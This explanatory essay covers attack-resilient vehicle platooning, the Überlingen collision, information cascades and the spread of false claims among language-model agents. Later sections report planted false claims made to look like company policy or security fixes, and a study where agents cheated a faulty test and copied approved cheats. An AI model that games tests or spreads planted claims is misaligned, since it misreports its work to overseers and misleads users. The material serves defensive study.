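Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti (2024), in *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection*, designed a controller that is meant to avoid collisions even if nobody ever detects the attack. Let $g$ be the gap, $d$ the target gap, $v$ the follower's speed, $v_a$ the speed of the car ahead and $v^*$ the platoon's agreed speed. The follower's acceleration is

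$$k(g-d)+c(v_a-v)+kh(v^*-v)+s$$

where $k$, $c$ and $h$ are fixed positive numbers and $s$ is the input from the transmitted signal, in the simplest case the acceleration of the car ahead. The first three terms need only the car's own sensors and the agreed speed. The third keeps disturbances from growing as they pass down the platoon, which ordinary cruise control can't do at a fixed distance without such a term.

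The car sets $s$ to zero if the gap is too short for the closing speed. In the simulations, the limit is 3.5 seconds times the closing speed, because a car at its top speed of 100 km/h takes 3.5 seconds to stop under full braking. If both cars brake fully, the closing speed can't rise, so the gap can't run out before the follower stops. At this limit, the terms based on the car's own sensors already produce full braking, and a false signal can no longer counteract them. A second rule caps the acceleration the signal can add, so that the car rarely reaches the limit.

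Lyons and colleagues simulated 11 vehicles at 90 km/h with 6-metre gaps. They fed every follower false acceleration data for 100 seconds, with attack detection turned off, and then made the leader brake as hard as it could. In 1,000 runs for each of three types of false signal, their controller had no collisions. A predictive controller, at the better of two settings, avoided a collision during the final braking in 28 to 54% of cases.

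The attacker could still change the gap. If the follower adds a constant false acceleration $a$, the gap settles at $d-a/k$. With $k=2.457$, a false acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared shortens the gap by 2 metres, to 4 metres. The shortest gap in the simulations with constant signals was also 4 metres. A false report of braking widens the gap, which wastes fuel and road space but doesn't cause a crash.

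However, the guarantee assumes accurate sensors, identical brakes and an immediate response. At 90 km/h, a delay of 0.24 seconds would use up the whole 6 metres in a full stop. The 0.6-second radar delay in the earlier example would be far too long. The limit on $s$ keeps a false signal from overriding the brakes, but the follower still loses the time that a true signal would have saved.

The researchers also tested the design on four small robot cars half a metre apart. The leader's signal alternated between full acceleration and full braking every five seconds, and the robots did not collide. But the robots couldn't measure relative speed well enough, so each used the speed that the robot ahead transmitted. The attacker falsified only the acceleration, so the test doesn't show that the fallback works when all messages are unreliable.

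To detect an attack, each car predicts its speed relative to the car ahead from its own acceleration and the acceleration that car transmits, then compares the prediction with the relative speed it measures. If the mismatch exceeds a limit for half a second, the car stops using the transmitted acceleration. On the robots, this took a few seconds. The platoon then moved the suspected car to the back, where no car behind it could be misled by its transmissions.

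A dishonest vehicle could exploit this response by pretending it no longer trusts the vehicle ahead. The platoon would then rearrange itself with the dishonest vehicle as leader. Lyons and colleagues consider this a minor threat because it can happen only once. But a leader sets the pace for everyone, and van der Heijden and colleagues note that an attacker in that position controls the whole platoon.

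### Setting the gap by trust

A follower can also keep a larger gap behind a partner it trusts less. Li, Yu and Lu (2026), in *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning*, propose this for an automated truck behind one with a human driver. The follower scores the driver's reliability $T$ from 0 to 1, based on steadiness, obedience to traffic rules and adaptation to conditions. It then sets the gap to

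$$d=d_{\min}\left[1+\kappa(1-T)\right]$$

At 100 km/h, the minimum gap $d_{\min}$ is one second of travel, or 27.8 metres. With $\kappa=0.5$, the gap is 37.5 metres at a trust of 0.3 and 41.7 metres at zero trust. Trust can't shrink the gap below the minimum, which leaves a full second to react. The gap therefore doesn't rely on a good signal to be safe, even if a driver earns trust and then makes a mistake.

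In the simulation, the driver's performance drops sharply for half a second, and the gap widens by about 10 metres almost at once. A real truck could not widen the gap that quickly. If it slowed at 2 metres per second squared while the leader held its speed, it would need about 3.2 seconds to add 10 metres, so the extra space is useful only if trust falls well before the dangerous moment.

The driver may also see the wider gap as excessive and trust the automated truck less. In the model, a less trusting driver drives less smoothly, which lowers the follower's trust. This effect is weak with the chosen settings, because the driver expects a gap of about 30.6 metres and a gap of 37.5 metres still scores 0.90 out of 1. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the model on real drivers.

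A receiver can ignore a partner until it has enough evidence to trust that partner, instead of adjusting a margin. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) describes the tradeoff for two merging platoons that must agree on a speed. The vehicles accept malicious data if they wait only briefly before trusting each other, but a longer wait delays agreement.

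In *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (Kaminsky, Vékássy and colleagues, 2026), each robot decides for itself how long to wait. It repeatedly tests each neighbour's link with a detector that only has to be better than chance. Testing after every reading gives a bad link many opportunities to pass by luck, so the test must account for this.

A simple test of this kind starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 1.5 when a reading looks honest and by 0.5 when it looks compromised. At most half of a compromised link's readings look honest, so its score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If an honest link looks honest 75% of the time, its score reaches 20 after about 23 readings. Kaminsky and colleagues use a more refined test with the same kind of guarantee.

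In one experiment, five honest robots had to agree on a direction while three malicious robots each posed as three. A detector compared the directions radio signals came from, since one robot's false identities all transmit from the same place. At an error limit of 5%, the honest robots needed about 40 readings per link to accept all the honest links, and they never accepted a malicious one. An earlier method sorted the links correctly after about 24 readings, but by then it had let in about 70 malicious messages per trial. With that method, the robots ended up outside the range of their original directions in all 35 trials.

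At ten readings a second, 40 readings would take four seconds. That is too long for two vehicles meeting for the first time at a junction, but negligible for trucks that travel together for hours. The guarantee also applies only if a link doesn't change. If an attacker takes over a vehicle that its partners have already accepted, the vehicle may still pass the test.

### When one partner falls back

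A car that stops trusting its partner's reports can endanger the car behind it. Suppose the cars in a platoon are travelling 6 metres apart at 30 metres per second, and one brakes to 15 metres per second to widen the gap ahead quickly. With a radar delay of 0.6 seconds, the car behind would gain 9 metres on it before responding, and so would hit it. If the braking car slowed by only 2 metres per second, the car behind would gain 1.2 metres. The braking car should also keep transmitting its own acceleration, which would cut the 9 metres to 3 if it braked hard.

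If an eight-vehicle platoon widens each gap by 12 metres, the last vehicle has to drop back 84 metres relative to the leader, which takes 42 seconds if it travels 2 metres per second slower. Van der Heijden and colleagues argue that the whole platoon should agree to switch to a fallback controller together, so that vehicles don't end up using different controllers. But an attacker can prevent agreement by jamming the radio, so the vehicles need to settle beforehand what each will do if messages stop or conflict.

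### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, shows what can happen when two partners act on information from different sources.

Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet and carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. TCAS units exchange radio signals and give the two crews coordinated instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late. He was working alone at two workstations, with his telephone and part of his radar system out of service.

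| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller began telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller began repeating his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 seconds | TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend faster |
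| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 seconds | TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller also told them that the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was to the left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided.

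The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not intervened. TCAS would normally have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. Climbing and descending were each safe only if the other aircraft did something different, so neither was the cautious choice in itself. The asymmetric rule has the same limit on the road, where braking is cautious only if the vehicle behind can respond in time.

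The written rules did not settle whether pilots should obey TCAS or air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but elsewhere it described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding collisions. International documents also let pilots use their own judgement. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the investigators found that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned, and that the difference between those procedures led to the accident.

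The controller couldn't correct his instruction because he didn't know the Boeing was descending. International procedures barred controllers from interfering once a pilot reported a TCAS instruction, but the aircraft didn't automatically send TCAS instructions to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their instruction to descend 23 seconds after receiving it, but the controller was busy with another aircraft and did not hear them.

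TCAS could reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite. Its designers allowed this only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would have made crews trust it less. For instance, the aircraft already had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. BFU found that the conditions were not met while both aircraft were descending, so TCAS's instruction to the Tupolev was still to climb.

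A connected car could announce its retreat in its next message, about a tenth of a second later. An attacker could fake that announcement, but the cars behind can still accept it readily if they respond by widening their gaps gently, because a false one would waste only a little time and road space. They should require much better evidence before accepting an announcement that it is safe to close up again.

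## Stopping a false report from spreading through a joint plan

When a car brakes because an attacker has falsely reported a pedestrian, the cars behind it brake too. If the car also includes the pedestrian in its own messages, vehicles that never heard from the attacker get the false report from an honest source. This is an error cascade, in which one false claim spreads through agents that build on each other's outputs. Agents can cause a cascade by copying earlier choices instead of using their own evidence, by mistaking one report that arrives by several routes for independent confirmation, or by relying on an earlier step of a plan without checking it.

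### Following the vehicles ahead

Suppose a road is closed and drivers can turn left or right to get around the closure, but one way is a dead end. Each way is equally likely to be the open one. Drivers arrive one at a time. Each has private evidence that points to the open way 70% of the time and can see which way earlier drivers turned, but not why. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) used a model with this structure to explain why people conform.

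The first vehicle follows its own evidence. If it turns left and the second vehicle's evidence also points left, the second turns left. If the second's evidence points right, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and it picks at random. Suppose both turn left. That is about three times as likely if left is open as if it is a dead end:

$$\frac{0.7\times(0.7+0.15)}{0.3\times(0.3+0.35)}=\frac{0.595}{0.195}\approx3.05$$

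If the third vehicle's own evidence points right, the vehicle multiplies these odds by 3/7, which still leaves 1.3 to 1 in favour of left, so it turns left whatever its evidence. The fourth vehicle learns nothing from that turn, so it is in the same position and also turns left, as does every vehicle after it.

Even though every vehicle reasons correctly, the formulas give a 25% chance that the line settles on the dead end, not much below the 30% chance for a lone vehicle. The chance that no herd has formed after ten vehicles is 0.04%. If eleven vehicles had each recorded a choice before seeing the others' choices, then followed the majority, they would have been right 92% of the time.

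A hundred left turns may therefore provide little more evidence than the first two, which makes a herd easy to break. One public report favouring the right-hand route, as reliable as a single vehicle's evidence, lowers the odds to 1.3 to 1, and the next vehicle whose own evidence points right will turn right. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that even a slightly weaker public signal is enough. But an attacker who controls the first two vehicles can send all the others the wrong way if the others assume everybody ahead is honest.

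The order in which agents report also matters. If the best-informed vehicle goes first, the second defers to it and later vehicles follow, so the whole group relies on one vehicle's evidence. Later vehicles do better if the first is slightly less accurate than they are, because the second then relies on its own evidence. A group that has to report in turn should therefore usually have its best-informed member go last.

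Herding is less of a problem if agents share their evidence instead of only their choices, because enough contrary evidence can then reverse an early mistake. Bikhchandani and colleagues also cite a proof by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right action when agents choose from a continuous range. A partner that reports a 62% probability for the left-hand route is thus more useful than one that only turns left. In a later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that learning from others can pool information efficiently but that cascades can stop learning completely.

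### One source by several routes

Double counting, as noted earlier, is harder to avoid once a third agent joins the exchange.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is at a busy crossing, and a car should stop unless that chance is below 0.99%. Assume also that dishonest senders report the opposite of the truth. A partner with a trust weight of 0.9 and the same sensor as before reports "clear", which lowers the chance to 4%, so the car should still stop. A second vehicle then repeats the partner's report as if it were its own, without having checked the crossing. If the car counts this as new evidence, the chance falls to 0.7% and the car drives on.

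Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that a receiver can't generally detect such copies from the content of reports, because identical reports may come from two cameras and very different reports from one. Bara calls a report that adds nothing to those already received an epistemic Sybil, after the attack in which one participant poses as many. In tests with language-model agents, Bara combined reports as if they were independent. The combined estimate's range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from the same source.

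Grouping similar reports did not reliably show how many sources they came from. The number of groups the software found changed by 1.4 on average when Bara changed only how the reports presented their evidence, but by just 0.04 when the true number of sources quadrupled. The receiver therefore needs a record of where each report came from.

Reports from one source can still add some information, because different agents may notice different things in the same scan. If the errors of $k$ reports are normally distributed with equal variance and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the reports are worth

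$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.7, 32 reports are worth 1.4 independent ones, and no number of reports can be worth more than $1/0.7$, or 1.43.

Telling an agent to count each source only once can make its estimates worse if the errors in that source's reports are independent. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave language models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how reliable and how closely related the reports were. They compared the models' probabilities with the exact answers, with and without an instruction to count only the first report from each source. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5's answers also got worse in that case, but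 they improved when the reports were exact copies.

Having one agent review the others' conclusions may not stop a false report from spreading. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents may provide less independent information than their number suggests if they share a model family, a document collection or a tool.

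A false report can persist in shared memory after a conversation ends. *Beyond Memory Majority* (2026) describes agents that write several entries based on one source, and later agents that count those entries as a majority. It proposes using the entries' content and a record of their origins to estimate how many independent sources they came from.

### When a claim becomes a premise

In a joint plan, an agent may rely on a claim without checking whether it is true. One language-model agent might choose a software library, a second might write code that uses it, and a third might check only that the code runs. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) modelled how a false claim spreads through such a group, much as epidemiologists model the spread of an infection.

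Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, and let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if agent $i$ reads agent $j$'s output and 0 if it does not. The adoption rate $\beta$ is the probability that output relying on the claim makes a reader adopt it. The recovery rate $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the claim in a given round. The model is then

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_j\bigl(1-\beta a_{ij}s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

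The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one partner's output persuades an agent that does not yet rely on the claim, assuming each output acts independently.

While few agents have adopted the claim, all the $s_i$ are small and their products are negligible. If $A$ is the matrix of the $a_{ij}$, the model simplifies to

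$$\mathbf{s}(t+1)\approx\bigl[(1-\delta)I+\beta A\bigr]\mathbf{s}(t)$$

The largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets is $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$, where $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius of the network, the size of the largest eigenvalue of $A$. The claim grows at first if this exceeds 1, that is, if

$$\beta\rho(A)>\delta$$

To estimate the rates, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape. The spectral radii below follow from their descriptions of the networks:

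| Network | Adoption rate $\beta$ | Recovery rate $\delta$ | Spectral radius | $\beta\rho(A)$ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent linked both ways to the other four | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | At most 1.73 | At most 1.47 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |

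In the fully connected group, $\beta\rho(A)$ is about 60 times the recovery rate, and the expected number of agents with the codeword initially grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round ($1-0.025+1.48$). If one agent starts with the codeword, the expected share in the full model is 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. Raising the recovery rate $\delta$ alone could not prevent early growth, because $\delta$ can't exceed 1 and $\beta\rho(A)$ is 1.48. To prevent early growth at the fitted recovery rate, the adoption rate $\beta$ would have to fall below about 0.006.

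The condition fails for the one-way chain. The spectral radius reflects loops through which a claim can return and reinforce itself. This chain has none, so its spectral radius is zero and the condition predicts no growth at any adoption rate. But an error with a 0.92 chance of surviving each handover has a $0.92^4$, or 72%, chance of surviving four. An agent that misses the codeword in one round can also pick it up in the next, which helps explain why 92% of agents had it at the end. That share was higher than in the chain with links back, even though the condition assigns a higher risk to a chain with at least one such link. For a plan that runs in one direction, designers should multiply the survival rates of the handovers instead of using the condition.

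Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic rather than a guarantee. Its rates also come from agents repeating a meaningless codeword, which is easier than accepting a false claim. When the researchers fitted the model to records of real attacks, two frameworks with the same star shape had adoption rates of 0.22 and 0.47, so the message-passing software matters as well as the shape.

They also planted an outdated notice about a data source in six popular frameworks for running groups of agents. In five of them, every agent had adopted it by the end, even when one agent was a reviewer. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with another agent reached only 10 to 16%. The later a correction came, the more work had to be undone. When it came at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds of earlier work depended on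 the false notice, compared with 3.9 at step 6.

An attacker can make a false claim spread by making it sound official or urgent. In almost every setting, plainly stated false claims reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. When the attacker presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final result in 77 to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in the sixth.

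### Tracking each claim

Xie and colleagues placed a tracking layer between the agents to contain such claims. It splits every message into single claims and compares each with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass through. If a claim contradicts them, the layer returns the message to its sender for correction, along with the conflicting evidence. It handles the remaining claims in one of three modes. The fast mode passes them on with a warning that they are unconfirmed. The balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as coordinators, and the strict mode checks them all.

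| Defence | Runs in which the false claim did not reach the result | Runs with a usable result free of it | Average time per such run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Tracking, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
| Tracking, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 180 s |
| Tracking, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 218 s |

The paper's claim that tracking prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs is based on these averages, but results in individual settings were sometimes much worse. On LangGraph, one of the star-shaped frameworks, the fast mode kept out only 58% of claims disguised as company policy, and all three modes kept out 77% of those disguised as security fixes. An earlier defence that checks whole messages kept false claims out of 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs ended with a usable result, because it often stopped the work too.

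Detection helped little unless the layer also blocked messages. When the researchers turned blocking off, the false claim stayed out of the result in 3.1% of runs, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence.

Even with blocking, tracking probably delays a false claim more than it eliminates it. In one fully connected group, the fast mode cut the fitted adoption rate from 0.26 to 0.05, and the final share of agents relying on the claim fell from 76% to 17%. But the fitted recovery rate was zero, so the condition for growth still held, and in the model the claim would keep spreading if the agents worked for longer. Xie and colleagues also did not test attackers who watch the defence and adapt to it.

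### When errors shrink along a chain

Passing an answer along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three language models about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored how unsupported each claim was, from 0 to 1. In 250 chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last.

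The same chains also lost some correct information, and factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. When the researchers followed individual claims from one answer to the next, they found that the next model had:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Left an error unchanged | 21.3% |
| Made an error less serious | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Made an error worse | 7.3% |
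| Damaged or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning | 1.6% |

Part of the improvement came from the order of the models. The averages for each model and position match exactly if the main runs always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, which would mean that the last answer came from a different model than the first, as well as being refined. A separate comparison of six orders suggests that refinement helped too, since GPT-5.3's score fell from 0.418 when it answered first to 0.326 or 0.338 when it answered last. The lowest scores, 0.263 and 0.271, came from chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B.

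These errors shrank while the planted claims in the other study spread, probably because later agents could check the errors but not the planted claims. A model that knows how photosynthesis works can correct an earlier answer about it, but it can't tell from general knowledge whether a company has moved its data. A vehicle that can't see past the van likewise has no way to correct a claim about the hidden crossing. Jamshidi and colleagues did not test deliberate deception either.

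### Approval spreads cheating

A system can make a false claim more persuasive by approving it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An agent that cheated wrote code to produce the wrong answer the test expected, so its passing result was a false report that the code worked.

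The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work.

Reversing the approval reduced copying but didn't stop it. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. Agents may have copied even rejected cheats because a cheat also shows how to pass the test.

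Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate warned about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when the system had already accepted it. Restarting with a clean context also helped. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

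Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. By the last round, 30% of agents were cheating when 64 planted honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when those honest agents posted warnings.

The results depended heavily on the model. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

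### What containment costs in speed

Private first estimates can stop herding with almost no delay. Each agent commits to an answer before it sees the others', and the group then combines the answers. Five agents that are each right 70% of the time would reach the right majority 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the fifth agent in a line where agents copy earlier answers. The agents can work at the same time, so the group waits for one answer and an exchange instead of five answers in a row. Vehicles can do this by marking which detections come from their own sensors and broadcasting those detections in every cycle. But if all five agents start from the same false report, they won't detect it by comparing private estimates.

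Agents can record sources with little overhead by attaching only an identifier for the original observation to each report. The receiver can then count repeated evidence once and, if the observation proves false, find the conclusions that depend on it. Checking every claim is much slower. In tests by Xie and colleagues, even the fast mode took 58 seconds longer per successful run than self-review, which is far too slow for a junction. A signature can stop a vehicle from changing another's report, but a dishonest vehicle could still copy the content and sign it as a new observation.

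*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent record how strongly it holds a belief, how uncertain it is, what evidence supports the belief, how reliable the source is and how easily somebody could manipulate the agent into changing it. The system would block large changes in belief that have little evidence behind them. It would also discount agreement among agents that share sources or appear to coordinate.

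In a prototype, this approach cut unsafe answers in 1,013 deception tests from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. The tests did not measure whether the approach stops a claim from spreading between agents, and the paper's other simulations rest on assumed behaviour. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer adds complexity and may block too much.

When there is no time to check every claim, a checkpoint before an irreversible step puts the delay where a mistake would do the most harm. If an error has a 72% chance of surviving four handovers, and a check just before the final action catches 80% of the errors that reach it, the chance that the agents act on the error falls to 14%. The same check after the first agent would reduce this risk equally and save the later agents from wasted work, but it would miss errors introduced later. For the car, the last useful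 checkpoint is the last point at which it can still stop. If it has no independent evidence by then, it can slow down.

Cutting links slows honest reports as well as false ones. If five vehicles pass a report along a chain and each handover takes one 100-millisecond cycle, the last vehicle gets it after 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 6 metres. A direct broadcast would take one cycle, in which the car travels 1.5 metres. Cutting links also may not slow an error much. With the fitted rates, the codeword's initial growth factor in the star is 2.3, close to the 2.5 in the fully connected group, because each message in the star was more persuasive. A missing link can also cut the car off from the only vehicle that can see the crossing.

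Vehicles could limit what they relay instead of removing links. Because a false "clear" can do more harm than a false warning, they could pass on warnings with the original source attached but send "clear" only for areas their own sensors cover. They would also need to limit how far a warning travels, or an attacker could slow traffic several streets away by reporting one nonexistent pedestrian.
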